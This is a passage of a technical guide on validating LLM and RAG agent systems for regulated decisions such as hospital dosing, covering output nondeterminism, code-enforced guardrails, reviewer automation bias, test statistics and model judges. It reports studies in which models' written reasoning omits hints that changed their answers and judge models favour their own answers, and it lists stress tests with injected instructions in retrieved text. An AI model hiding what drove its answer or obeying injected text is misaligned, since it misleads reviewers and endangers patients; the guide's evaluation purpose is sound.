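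A tiny rounding difference in an early token can grow, because each token affects the ones after it. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that this effect is especially pronounced in reasoning models, where it can lead to different chains of thought. It also reports that changing the batch size, the number of GPUs or the GPU version could alter the responses.

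Output varies much more between runs for models on outside servers than for models on an organisation's own machines. In 4,104 experiments at temperature 0 with fixed seeds, *Same Prompt, Different Answer* found that models behind commercial interfaces reproduced their output 22.1% of the time, compared with 95.6% for local models.

The most useful measurements for regulated work come from *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*, which examined what changed as well as how often. It tested 14 commercial deployments, each consisting of one model reached through one provider's interface, on 70 questions about blood glucose meters. Each question came with the relevant regulatory documents, and the model had to label a requirement as satisfied, not satisfied or impossible to determine, and quote its evidence. The table shows, for some of the deployments,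 how many of the 70 questions had at least one difference among five runs on the same day.

| Model and route | Label changed | Cited passages changed | Any text changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, Gemini API | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Amazon Bedrock | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude API | 4 | 11 | 31 |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI API | 6 | 11 | 70 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude API | 11 | 23 | 70 |
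| GPT-6 Luna, Azure | 18 | 25 | 70 |
| Gemma 4 31B on the study's own server | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Many of the commercial deployments rejected or ignored the temperature setting, so the results show the variation a customer would see and are not a pure test of temperature 0. Claude Haiku 4.5 did run at temperature 0, and its results still differed by route. A record that gives only the model's name therefore omits the route, which can affect the answer.

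In one case, the company had to test at least two meters, with at least ten measurements per glucose level on each. Three runs of Opus 5.5 could not determine whether it had done this, one found that it had, and one found that it hadn't. The last two cited the same document but relied on different studies in it.

Testing on a single day can miss changes. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the same label in all five runs of each day, but its label changed between days on one or two questions, depending on the route. Overall, 12 of the 14 deployments changed at least one label, either within a day or between days. Five identical runs are also weak evidence of stability. If each run had a 45% chance of giving a different result, all five would still match about 5% of the time (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05).

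When the study shortened its prompts by sending only six retrieved passages, as a RAG system would, nine of the 14 deployments still changed their text on nearly every question.

Search results can change as well. *On The Reproducibility Limitations of RAG Systems* (2025) reports identical results from repeated searches on several kinds of index from FAISS, a widely used search library. In the medical device study, however, rebuilding an index from the same vectors in Elasticsearch, a common search system, changed the results of 3 of 33 queries under default settings. Adding a document and then deleting it also changed Elasticsearch's keyword rankings. A hospital should therefore keep the index itself, since rebuilding it from the same documents may not give the same search results.

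The study's own pipeline removed all this variation on one type of processor. It produced identical output at every stage for 337 documents and 776 assessments, even after interruptions and on a second machine. In a separate test, making the model's output independent of batch size added 18% to the running time. But on a different type of processor, 34 of the 776 labels changed. The study's author works for the company that sells the pipeline, and nobody outside the company had reproduced the result.

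In an agent loop, the steps vary much more between runs than the final answer does. In *DFAH-Bench*, Khatchadourian ran GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 three times on each of 100 invented financial cases. The table gives the average share of the three runs that matched the most common result, so the lowest possible score is 33%.

| What had to match | GPT-5.6 Terra | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
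| Final decision | 95.1% | 94.2% |
| Names of the tools, in order | 69.4% | 66.9% |
| Names, inputs and results of the tools | 51.5% | 45.0% |

Some of these differences are harmless, such as a reworded note to a colleague, but others change the evidence. In one case, Sonnet called the same four tools in the same order in all three runs and always decided to escalate. But one run used a search term that found nothing, while the other two found a summary of 50 earlier cases. Someone who tried to reproduce the run that found nothing could easily get the summary and wrongly conclude that the original decision had rested on those 50 cases.

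A rerun tests the current system, so it cannot replace the original record. Exact reruns also matter less for a dose if ordinary software makes the final comparison.

### Whether the written reasoning explains the answer

A ReAct record also contains the model's thoughts. These may leave out something that affected the answer, so they may not give all the reasons for it, although Yao and colleagues suggested in 2022 that they could be read as the reasons.

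In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic researchers tested whether models' written reasoning mentions what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one option. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had very probably influenced it, so an honest account of the reasoning should mention the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. Both models are old and the hints were artificial, so the percentages may not apply to current systems, but the experiment shows that a model can write a plausible argument that omits what changed its answer.

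In a dosing system, the pharmacist's own wording could act as a hint. If the pharmacist asked, "The full dose is still fine, isn't it?", the model might agree because of the phrasing and then write an argument about thresholds.

Results from 2026 also support this, though less directly. Opus 5.5's reasons differed between runs on all 70 questions about glucose meters, although its label changed on only 11. In the escalation case above, Sonnet gave a different reason for escalating in each of the three runs. These results show that the recorded explanation is one of several the model could have given for the same decision. They don't prove that the explanations were false, because different wording can express the same reason.

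An auditor should treat the parts of a run record differently:

| Part of the record | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Tool call and its inputs | The software received this request | Why the model made it |
| Tool result | The model could have used this information | Whether the model did use it |
| Result of a software check | The values passed or failed this rule | Whether the rule was the right one |
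| The model's thoughts | The model produced this text | Whether it describes what determined the answer |
| The reviewer's decision | This person accepted or changed the answer | How carefully they checked it |

The first two rows depend on ordinary software writing the log. Any summary the model gives of its own searches in the answer, such as "I checked the current edition", belongs in the same category as its thoughts.

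The thoughts are still worth keeping for engineers. A thought such as "the edition doesn't matter here" is a good clue about where a run went wrong, and an engineer can test it by changing the edition and asking again. The same caution applies to labels that a model adds to its evidence, like those in the nuclear licensing agent.

### Moving guarantees out of the prompt

If the model's account of its own behaviour is unreliable, a prompt instruction is a weak guarantee of what the model will do. Ahn and Kim (2026), in *From Prompts to Contracts*, rebuilt an assistant that writes investment briefings so that ordinary code enforces its main rules. They call this code a harness and each rule it can check a contract.

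The system covers 25 listed Korean companies. Its knowledge base contains 113 short claims, such as Samsung Electronics' revenue in 2024, each linked to a registered source and a company. When a user asks a question, code identifies the company and selects the claims. A language model only turns them into readable text. Code then checks that text for broken links, leaked internal identifiers and forbidden advice to buy or sell. If the text fails, code uses a template to build the answer from the same claims, without a language model.

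Ahn and Kim tested whether the code was necessary by keeping the model the same (Claude Sonnet 4) and changing only how the system enforced its rules. They ran 40 scenarios three times each, including ten designed to provoke the model into giving investment advice or revealing internal data.

| How the system enforced the rules | Answers with violations | Questions blocked | Usable answers |
|---|---|---|---|
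| Instructions in the prompt only | 30 | 0 | 120 of 120 |
| A separate filter that could edit or refuse answers | 0 | 32 | 88 of 120 |
| The harness | 0 | 0 | 120 of 120 |

With instructions alone, all 30 runs of the provocative scenarios broke a rule, and none of the 90 ordinary runs did. The separate filter blocked 28 of the provocative runs and 4 of the ordinary ones.

The comparison is good evidence for using code, but it somewhat favours the harness. The test counted the same kinds of violation that the harness blocks, so the harness was almost certain to score zero. "Usable" is also a generous term, because it includes the 30 answers that broke the rules.

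Ahn and Kim also swapped the model at the writing step, using Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash for 90 runs each. The harness's own checks, such as those for leaks and investment advice, passed in all 270 runs, but 72 runs failed at least one of the other checks. In 18 of the 270 runs, the model's answer lacked the references to the claims that the harness had selected. When an answer concerns a dose, the system should block it if a reference is missing, rather than only record the failure.

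The study measured whether the system followed its rules, not whether the claims were right. If a hospital registered "halve the dose below 30" as a current claim, the harness would enforce it even if it was wrong. The design still suits dosing. Staff could approve each threshold once, with its edition and exceptions, and a template could write the recommendation if the model's version failed a check. The model would then have very few opportunities to change a number.

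### Keeping a credit score apart from the text around it

*CredWise* (Tiwari, 2026) applies a similar separation to lending. A conventional statistical model estimates the chance that an applicant will default. Other parts of the system retrieve the lender's policy and run approved database queries, and a router sends each request to the right part. A reviewer receives the results side by side and makes the decision. Neither the retrieved policy nor any generated text can change the model's estimate.

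The explanation of the score comes from a method called SHAP, which divides it among the applicant's details:

f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ₁₈

Here f(x) is the model's output for applicant x, φ₀ is a baseline, and each remaining φ is the contribution of one of 18 features, such as income or existing debt. These contributions are a better basis for a refusal notice than a ReAct thought, because software calculates them from the model that produced the score. They describe how the model arrived at its score, not what causes people to default.

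Tiwari trained the scoring model on US loans from 2007 to 2016 and tested it on 56,311 loans from 2018. The model flagged about 65% of the borrowers who later defaulted. But only 26% of the borrowers it flagged did default, so a reviewer who refused everyone it flagged would turn away roughly three good borrowers for each bad one. The estimated probabilities were only slightly more accurate than giving every borrower the average default rate (a mean squared error of 0.1273, compared with 0.1327).

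The supporting parts did well on small tests. The best search method put the right policy section first for 26 of 28 questions, and the router handled 43 of 45 requests correctly. Tiwari checked the complete package on only one applicant, whose estimated chance of default was 61%. The package contained all the expected evidence, but no reviewers used it, so the study doesn't show whether the package improves lending decisions.

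The explanations are also a problem because two of the features largely reflect the lending platform's earlier judgement of the borrower. One is the loan's interest rate, which had the largest average effect on the score, and the other is the platform's own credit grade. A notice that gave these features as reasons would tell applicants little more than that the lender considered them risky, which may not satisfy Regulation B. Separating the evidence clearly makes this kind of problem visible, but someone still has to choose features that can serve as reasons.

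### What people catch when they review

All of these designs leave the final decision to a person, which helps only if that person notices mistakes. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Twelve of the suggestions were deliberately wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
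|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These effects are very large, and experience only partly reduced them. Comparing a clearance with a threshold is easier than reading a mammogram, so pharmacists would probably do better. But if 20 of 1,000 recommendations were wrong and reviewers caught 45% of the errors, they would still sign off on 11 wrong doses that would reach patients.

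An explanation can make this worse. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 308 people answered factual questions with a language model's help. Explanations made them rely more on the model's answers, right or wrong. They relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. The finding about sources is encouraging for systems that cite passages, although the participants were not professionals making decisions in their own field.

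Citing sources has limits too. Portincasa, Khalil and colleagues (2026), in *Ethical Considerations on Artificial Intelligence, Health and Health Care*, warn of "apparent transparency", where citations make an answer look evidence-based although it leaves out context or contrary findings. For example, the citation to the withdrawn edition would have made the pharmacist more confident in the wrong answer.

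People want to see how a system reached its answer. Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *RAGTrace*, interviewed 12 experts and found that six of seven specialists from outside AI did not clearly understand how RAG retrieves its information. All of them thought understanding it would increase their trust. Greater trust isn't necessarily good, since reviewers need to accept right answers and reject wrong ones.

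A review screen should therefore help the pharmacist check the facts that decide the dose. It can show the clearance, the threshold, the edition and its status at the top, with the passage open beside them. The model's reasoning should go behind a link, because it makes the recommendation more persuasive without adding evidence. For high-risk drugs, the hospital could ask the pharmacist to enter a dose before seeing the recommendation, and have the software flag any disagreement. This takes more time, but it lets the pharmacist first judge the dose without the system's influence.

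### Signing off

The pharmacist should be able to accept, change, reject or refer a recommendation with equal ease. If rejecting it requires a written justification and accepting it takes one click, busy staff will accept more than they should. Requiring a short reason for every decision is fairer and lets the hospital compare reviewers and sites later.

The signature should apply to the exact answer and passages that the pharmacist saw, which the software can identify by their hashes. If someone corrects the recommendation, the software should create a new version and require a new signature. The log can also record whether the pharmacist opened the passages and how long the review took. Hundreds of two-second approvals in a row suggest that review has become a formality, though a single one in a simple case doesn't prove carelessness.

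The medical device study sensibly separates the system's preliminary assessment from the expert's judgement, and treats only the judgement as the official quality record. The hospital still needs to keep both and link them, so that someone can later tell whether the pharmacist agreed with the assessment, corrected it or followed a mistake in it.

### Privacy and retention

A complete run record contains sensitive information, including the patient's test results and anything the pharmacist typed. The hospital should restrict who can read the record and keep the patient's identity in a separate store, linked by a number. It should also find out what data the model's provider keeps, because each prompt sends some of this information outside the hospital.

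A hash does not make patient data anonymous. Clearance has only a few hundred plausible values, so anyone could calculate the hash of each one and see which matches. Adding a key to the calculation prevents this, as long as the key stays secret.

How long to keep the records depends on the decision, and the legal minimum for AI logs is often too short. Manufacturers of medical devices in the EU must keep technical documentation for at least 10 years, or 15 for implants, but providers may retire a hosted model with only months' notice. An organisation that must keep records for a decade or more cannot count on being able to rerun the model, so it has to store the original outputs.

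Data protection law generally limits how long an organisation may hold personal data, which is another reason to store patient data separately. When the retention period ends, the hospital can delete the patient's details and keep the passages, versions and check results, which contain nothing personal and may still help explain a fault in the system.

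## Testing the system before and during use

Reviewers miss many mistakes, so a hospital needs to know how often its system makes them before pharmacists start relying on it. The hospital also needs to keep checking the error rate after launch, because the model, the prompt and the guidance will all change.

### Building the question set

The best test questions come from the hospital's own past cases. For each one, two pharmacists should independently write the right answer and list the patient data and passages it depends on, including the edition of each passage. If they disagree, the question may be ambiguous or the guidance unclear, and it is better to find that out before the test.

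A test set made up of ordinary cases will contain too few dangerous ones. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) tested 34 models on clinical questions and found that high-risk errors were concentrated in a few of the questions. When the models answered from memory, more than half of them made a high-risk error on each of the 15 worst questions, and all 34 got the worst one wrong. A hospital should therefore add cases where a mistake is likely or harmful, such as patients on dialysis or with a clearance between 30 and 45, where the two editions disagree.

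A question set can also cover less than its size suggests. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that 66% of their 200 nuclear questions effectively need only two steps, and that their questions use 19% of the pages in one of the two chapters.

If there are too few real cases, staff can invent some. Sutradhar and colleagues fixed the reference answers to their workplace questions before generating the emails that contained the evidence, and the emails could add only details that left the answers unchanged. A hospital could similarly decide on the patient's details and the correct dose before writing the records. All of the questions in the workplace study had answers, but a dosing test also needs questions that the system should refuse to answer.

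Staff should set aside part of the collection for the final test and not look at it while they adjust the system.

### Scoring the parts separately

| Part | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Retrieval | Share of the required passages that the searches returned, in the right edition |
| Answer | Whether the dose and its exceptions match the pharmacists' answer |
| Citations | Citation recall and precision |
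| Abstention | Share of unanswerable questions referred; share of answerable ones referred needlessly |
| Path | Whether the run made every required check; its steps, time and cost; whether repeated runs agree |

Better retrieval does not always lead to better answers, according to earlier legal studies cited in *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German public law exams. An organisation that measures only retrieval could spend months on improvements that users never notice.

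Combining the scores can hide a serious failure. Sutradhar and colleagues calculate a final score like this:

0.30 × completeness + 0.30 × soundness + 0.15 × relevance + 0.15 × faithfulness + 0.10 × readability

Soundness measures factual accuracy against the reference answer. An answer that got zero for soundness and full marks for everything else would still score 0.70 overall. The two agents in the study averaged between 0.69 and 0.79, so a thorough, readable recommendation of the wrong dose could score about as well as a typical answer.

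### Comparing with simpler systems

The hospital should give the same questions to the agent loop, a fixed pipeline, and the model without documents. If the loop does no better than the pipeline, its extra cost is hard to justify. If the model without documents does nearly as well as the loop, the questions may be too easy, or the model may have memorised the guidance.

A third comparison is to paste the required passages straight into the prompt, which shows how well the model answers when the search is perfect. In the study of 34 clinical models, the average rate of high-risk errors was 12.0% when the models answered from memory and 2.6% when they were given clean evidence. If the hospital's loop does much worse than the model with pasted passages, the search needs improvement. If the two are close, improving the search will not help much.

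### Setting limits and sizing the test

The acceptance limits should depend on how much harm each type of error can do, and the hospital should write them down before it sees any results. It might accept needless referrals in up to 10% of cases but require that harmful doses occur in fewer than 0.1%.

A strict limit needs many test cases. If the true error rate is p, the chance that n independent cases are all correct is (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, that chance must be at most 5% when p is 1%:

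0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

The hospital therefore needs 299 cases without an error. For a limit of 0.1%, it needs 2,995. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives the same numbers for tests of harmful output. If there are no errors in n cases, the true rate is probably below 3/n, a quick approximation called the rule of three.

Very small tests prove little. Ontario Power Generation's sample included six runs on energy board filings, all successful. The lower end of the 95% interval is the success rate at which six successes in a row would happen 2.5% of the time:

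p⁶ = 0.025, so p = 0.025^(1/6) ≈ 0.54

The data are therefore compatible with a system that fails almost half the time. (The calculation uses 2.5% because a two-sided interval leaves 2.5% at each end. A one-sided limit, like the one used for the 299 cases, would be 61%.)

The usual formula for error bars breaks down here:

p ± 1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / n )

With six successes in six runs, p is 1 and the error bars have no width, which wrongly implies that the system is certain never to fail. *Position* (2025), a paper on statistics for small tests of models, recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals instead. The 54% above comes from the exact Clopper-Pearson method, which also works for small samples.

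A hospital that plans for exactly 299 cases may reject a good system. If the system's true error rate is 0.5%, half the permitted rate, it has only a 22% chance of answering all 299 correctly. A larger test can allow for a few errors, since 473 cases with one error, or 628 with two, are enough to show a rate below 1%. The hospital must choose the number of cases in advance, because adding cases until the system passes would invalidate the 95% confidence level.

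These calculations also assume independent cases drawn at random from real use. Asking 30 questions ten times each does not give 300 independent cases. If the test contains extra difficult cases, the hospital can weight the results to match real use, as *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) suggests for AI systems in general. Suppose the system makes 4 errors in 400 routine cases and 10 in 100 difficult ones. The raw error rate is 14/500 = 2.8%. If only 5% of real cases are difficult, the expected rate in use is

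0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 10% = 1.45%

The 10% rate for difficult cases should still decide whether the system may handle them.

### Finding where a run went wrong

To explain a wrong answer, a reviewer compares the run record with the list of required passages.

| Failure | What the run record shows | What to repair |
|---|---|---|
| Passage missing from the collection | The index snapshot does not contain it | Document loading |
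| Passage present but not retrieved | The snapshot contains it and the model searched for it, but no result includes it | Splitting, search or reranking |
| Passage retrieved but misread | The model received it, but the answer contradicts it or leaves out a condition | The model or its instructions; move the comparison into ordinary software |
| Search stopped too early | The model finished without searching for a required item or opening its passage | The list of required evidence |
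| Wrong tool | The model called a tool that could not supply the item, or the right tool with invalid parameters | Tool descriptions, parameter checks or routing |

If the dialysis section is missing from the results, the queries show why. Either the model searched for exceptions and the search failed to return the section, or it stopped too early, without searching for exceptions. *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (2026) adds a third possibility, that no available tool could have done the task, in which case rewriting the tool descriptions will not help.

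Reviewers should check some correct answers too. *Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment* (2026) counts a run as a retrieval failure whenever necessary evidence is missing, even if the answer is correct. This rule is sensible for a hospital because a model that gives the right dose without retrieving the passage that supports it has probably answered from memory.

An early stop is easy to overlook when the search tool returns short extracts and the model has to open a passage to read it in full. Roh and Han (2026), in *Before Reasoning Can Fail*, studied 12,000 such runs with two older OpenAI models. On MuSiQue, a set of questions that need several facts, GPT-5 mini at its lowest reasoning setting answered 617 of 1,000 questions without opening a passage, and only 22.5% of those answers were correct. When the software required the model to open a passage before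 answering, accuracy on those 617 questions rose by 14.9 percentage points. Across all questions, the gain was 3.2 to 9.4 points, depending on the dataset. In the dosing case, an extract might show the threshold of 45 but cut off the reference to dialysis, so the record should state whether the model received an extract or the full passage.

Automatic scores are a poor substitute for reading the failures. Jeon and colleagues used such scores to sort 38 wrong answers into one retrieval failure, two hallucinations, six mixed cases and 29 problems of "expression / reasoning". They then excluded the 29 as mostly differences in wording, which left a failure rate of 4.5%. But their scores measure whether the evidence supports the answer and whether the agent retrieved enough of it, so they cannot distinguish a correct answer in different words from bad reasoning about the right passages. Until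 someone reads those 29 answers, the failure rate could be between 4.5% and 19%.

Reading the record has limits as well, because one early fault can change everything after it. In *When Failures Propagate*, Pothuru, Setty and Vidra (2026) introduced known faults, such as irrelevant or outdated evidence, into agents' runs, let the agents continue, and tested whether several methods could find the faulty step. For faults at the second or third step, a language model given the record and the correct answer to the task found the exact step in fewer than half of the failures. A simpler method found 91% of the faults at the first step but none of the later ones, because it nearly always picked the first step.

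Another method in the study was to correct one step at a time and check whether the answer became correct. When the fault was a changed fact at the second step, this method found the fault in 59% of 51 failures, compared with 49% for the model that read the record. The difference could easily be chance (p = 0.33). A hospital reviewer would have the list of required passages, which should make the fault easier to find, but it is still worth replaying the run with the suspected step corrected before paying for a repair.

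### How far to trust a model judge

A model judge grades an answer to a question, usually using a reference answer or a list of criteria. Organisations use judges mainly because experts are expensive. *Metric Match* (2026) reports that an oncologist's labelling can cost up to $500 an hour.

The simplest check on a judge is how often it agrees with people, but this figure can mislead. If 95% of answers are correct, a judge that approves everything agrees with the experts 95% of the time and catches no errors. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would happen by chance:

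κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The judge that approves everything has a kappa of 0, and a perfect judge has a kappa of 1.

Ferrazzi and colleagues had two people choose the better answer in 312 pairs from the grammar forum. They agreed with each other 71.9% of the time, and the judge agreed with people 65.4% of the time. If both options were equally popular, chance agreement would be 50%, and kappa would be about 0.44 for the people and 0.31 for the judge. The judge was only somewhat worse than a second person, but neither is reliable enough to decide which of two similar systems is better.

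In the nuclear study, two automatic grading methods agreed on 66.2% of answers. The methods were RAGAS, a set of scores that includes how well the retrieved evidence supports an answer, and a majority vote of three model judges. Much of the disagreement arose because they measured different things. In 29 cases, the evidence supported the answer but the judges marked it wrong. One such answer gave the correct volume of a reactor's pressurizer, 578 cubic feet, but the judges marked it wrong because it also gave the volume of one section. In the other 38 disagreements, mentioned earlier, the judges accepted the answer but the evidence was incomplete. Jeon and colleagues describe these as 19% of correct answers, but 38 is 19% of all 200 questions and about 23% of the correct answers.

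#### Judges in medicine

The best LLM judges now come close to experts on some medical tasks. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026) compared nine judges with ten physicians on 3,800 questions, each with five model-written answers. The best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, had a kappa of 0.694 against the physicians' consensus. The comparable figure for the physicians was 0.709.

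The same study found two problems that the averages do not show. Four of the five models that graded their own answers rated them more favourably than unrelated models did. The model judges also rarely declined to grade an answer. Physicians abstained more often on questions they found difficult, but seven of the nine model judges abstained at most 0.51% of the time, and two of the strongest never did.

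*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li et al., 2026) reviewed 134 studies. In the 13 that reported simple agreement between LLM judges and experts, agreement ranged from 66% to 96%, with a median of 83%. The result can depend heavily on what counts as the right grade. One judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority of experts only 51%.

The review also reported a result more relevant to dosing, in which Claude Opus 4.6 had a kappa of 0.78 when it checked ordinary medical concepts but only 0.24 when it checked concepts that researchers had altered. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) found a related weakness in a different judge, which relied on words shared with the reference answer and often missed errors of context. A hospital should therefore test its judge, as well as its citation checker, on answers with deliberate errors.

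#### Judges in law

Agreement with legal experts varies by area of law. In *GradeLegal* (2026), the best agreement with expert graders of German exam answers was 0.91 in public law but 0.60 in criminal law, measured by a weighted kappa that penalises larger differences more. *LexRubric* (2026), which has judges check answers against detailed criteria, reports a kappa of 0.589 with three legal experts.

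It also matters which way a judge errs. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a judge of answers about statutes agreed with people on 88.3% of answers, wrongly rejected 10.8%, and wrongly accepted 0.9%. A strict judge like this makes a system look worse than it is, which is the safer mistake. But only 28% of the answers were wrong, so that 0.9% is about 3% of the wrong answers.

Agreement between judges does not show that they are right. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) describes a Thai bar exam answer that reached an acceptable conclusion without citing the decisive provision. Three human examiners gave it 1, 7 and 8, while three model judges gave it 5.5, 5.5 and 6. The model judges agreed more closely, but the examiner who gave it 1 had the strongest case if the purpose was to check the legal basis. A comparable dosing answer would recommend half the dose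 without mentioning dialysis.

A judge that grades human writing reliably may also be unreliable on a model's writing. In *BenGER* (2026), another study of German law, a judge passed a statistical test of whether it could replace an expert on human-written solutions but failed it on model-written ones, which are the kind a hospital needs to grade.

#### Correcting a judge's scores

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) warns against running statistical tests on raw judge scores, even when the judge's agreement with people is high. In simulations, the risk of finding a difference that did not exist was often greatest when agreement was "almost perfect", probably because a consistent judge's remaining bias looks like a real effect. For example, if the judge slightly prefers longer answers, an agent loop that writes more than a pipeline could seem significantly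 better.

The remedy is to have people grade a random sample and use it to estimate the judge's bias. In its simplest form,

corrected score = judge's average on all answers + average of (human score − judge's score) on the sample

Suppose the judge approves 94% of 1,000 answers. In a random sample of 100 of those answers, it approves 93 and pharmacists approve 88. Subtracting this 5-point difference from 94% gives a corrected score of 89%. The full method also calculates a confidence interval and gives the judge's scores less weight when they are unreliable.

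Arawjo's software requires at least 15 human grades. Arawjo considers a judge too poor to use if the squared correlation between its scores and human scores is below 0.2, and worthwhile if it is at least 0.4. But 15 grades are far too few to detect rare, dangerous errors, and the correction fixes only the average grade, not the grades of individual answers. For a dosing system, pharmacists should grade every high-risk test case themselves and use a judge from a different model family for the rest. The judge's input should not reveal which system wrote an answer, and when the judge compares two answers, their order should be random.

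### Stress cases

Some failures are too rare to appear in a random sample, so staff have to create them in a test copy of the system.

| Case | How to create it | What the system should do |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicting editions | Label the withdrawn edition "current" | Reject it after checking the register, and use the current threshold |
| Missing fact | Remove the patient's clearance or the section on dialysis | Refer the case and name what is missing |
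| Question outside the collection | Ask about a drug the guidance does not cover | Abstain without borrowing the dose of a similar drug |
| Unreadable table | Load a poor scan, or shift the column headers | Catch the problem before indexing, or refer the case |
| Retrieved text that contains instructions | Add a harmless passage that reads like a command to the model | Treat it as text, with no change in tools or answer |

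Test questions that the collection cannot answer should include near misses. Ferrazzi and colleagues had a model write their out-of-scope questions and told it to avoid any overlap in meaning with the real ones, which would exclude near misses. A system can easily recognise that a cooking question does not belong in a finance collection. It is much harder to detect that guidance covers a drug's tablets but not its injections, and failing to do so could harm a patient.

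Instructions in retrieved text are a security problem as well as a source of errors. *Securing RAG* (2025) points out that a RAG system's exposure begins when documents are prepared and stored, so the test should cover every way text can enter the index. The software should also enforce its list of permitted tools regardless of what a passage contains.

### Retesting after a change

*Controls For Retrieval-Augmented Generation In GxP* (Köllisch and O'Connell, 2026) discusses RAG under GxP, the quality rules for medicines. Ulrich Köllisch, a data integrity consultant, says manufacturers cannot test a RAG system against one fixed output for each input, but notes that they already use statistics to validate processes whose results vary, such as visual inspection.

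Köllisch, a consultant, recommends keeping a registry of approved model versions, similar to the controls on ordinary software releases. Any change that could affect the model's behaviour or performance should create a new version, including a change to how the system prepares or embeds documents. By that standard, a new prompt would also require a new version. These recommendations are not legal requirements.

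The amount of retesting can depend on the change:

| Change | What to test again |
|---|---|
| New edition of the guidance | Questions that depend on it, with updated answers; the conflicting-edition cases; a sample of other questions |
| Text extraction, splitting or embedding model | Retrieval on every question, then complete runs |
| Prompt or tool description | Complete runs, abstention and stress cases |
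| Language model, provider or route | The full acceptance test, with repeated runs |
| Model judge | The answers that people have already graded, to recalculate the correction |

The old question set is useful for checking that a change has not broken anything. But if staff fix every failure and rerun the same 299 cases until all are correct, they have shown only that the system can answer those 299. To support a new claim that the error rate is below 1%, they need new cases.

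### Monitoring in use

Some changes happen without anyone at the hospital making them, like the day-to-day label changes in the glucose meter study. Running a small fixed set of questions every day would help reveal them. Other warning signs in the run records include a rise in referrals, recommendations that pharmacists reject, or runs that reach their step limit. A fall in rejections can also be a warning, because it may mean pharmacists have stopped checking.

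These signals will miss wrong answers that look normal, so pharmacists should also review a random sample without seeing their colleagues' decisions. Suppose they review 50 answers a week and the error rate rises to 2%. The chance of finding at least one error in a week is

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%

After four weeks the chance is about 98%, but it is only 63% if the rate is 0.5%, so a hospital that needs to detect rare errors quickly should review more of the high-risk cases.

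The hospital should decide in advance what will make it switch the system off. A single harmful dose that passed every check is a good reason to suspend recommendations for that drug. Staff can then search the run records for other answers that used the same passage and add the case to the test set before restoring the service.

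## What medical, legal and insurance systems have achieved

Most published tests of these systems are far too small to show that a system is safe for a decision like dosing, and many use invented cases. The tests do show large gains when retrieval or tools give a model information it would otherwise lack. Gains from replacing a good fixed pipeline with an agent loop are smaller and appear mainly on hard questions.

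Many systems that their makers call agentic are scripted workflows, in which the programmer sets the order of the steps and the model makes choices within some of them. A good result from a scripted workflow is weak evidence that a ReAct loop would work well, so it matters which kind each study tested.

### An oncology agent with 20 invented patients

*Development and validation of an autonomous artificial intelligence agent for clinical decision-making* (Ferber, El Nahhas et al., 2025) describes a system that plans cancer treatment, mainly for tumours of the digestive system. The system runs partly as an agent loop and partly as a script. In the first stage, GPT-4 chooses tools in rounds and can feed one tool's result into the next. The tools include image models, a calculator, web search and OncoKB, a database of cancer mutations and the drugs that target them. For one patient, the model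 used a tool to outline the same tumour on two scans, then used the calculator to find that it had grown by a factor of 2.14.

The second stage always runs, so the model can't skip the medical guidelines. The model splits the question into up to 12 smaller ones, the software retrieves passages from about 6,800 guidelines and other medical documents, and the model writes an answer with citations. The model can't go back to its tools after reading the passages, which Ferber and colleagues list as a limitation.

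The team wrote 20 fictional patient cases, and four clinicians with oncology expertise graded the results.

| What the clinicians graded | Result |
|---|---|
| Required tool calls that the agent made | 56 of 64 (87.5%) |
| Statements that were correct | 223 of 245 (91.0%) |
| Statements that were potentially harmful | 6 of 245 (2.4%) |
| Expected treatments and other key points that the answers included | 95 of 109 (87.2%) |
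| Citations that matched the statement | 194 of 257 (75.5%) |

The 91.0% is the share of statements that were correct, although the paper's abstract describes it as the share of cases with correct conclusions. The other 22 statements were wrong or harmful, an average of more than one per patient, and the six harmful ones could have affected up to six of the 20 patients. Because a treatment plan contains many statements, these totals do not show how many whole plans were safe to follow, which a doctor would want to know.

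The citations were less reliable than the statements. Only four contradicted the statement they were attached to, which Ferber and colleagues consider promising, but another 59 were irrelevant. A doctor who opened a source would therefore find no support about a quarter of the time.

GPT-4 alone included only 30.3% of the expected points. It had neither tools nor documents, so it could not measure the tumours or look up the mutations. The comparison shows that this information was essential, but the study did not test a fixed pipeline with the same tools, so it does not show whether the model needed to choose the tools itself.

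Ferber and colleagues ran each case once, but if GPT-4 refused to answer a medical question, they discarded the run and started again. They call the study a proof of concept, which is fair.

### Plain RAG on medical guidelines

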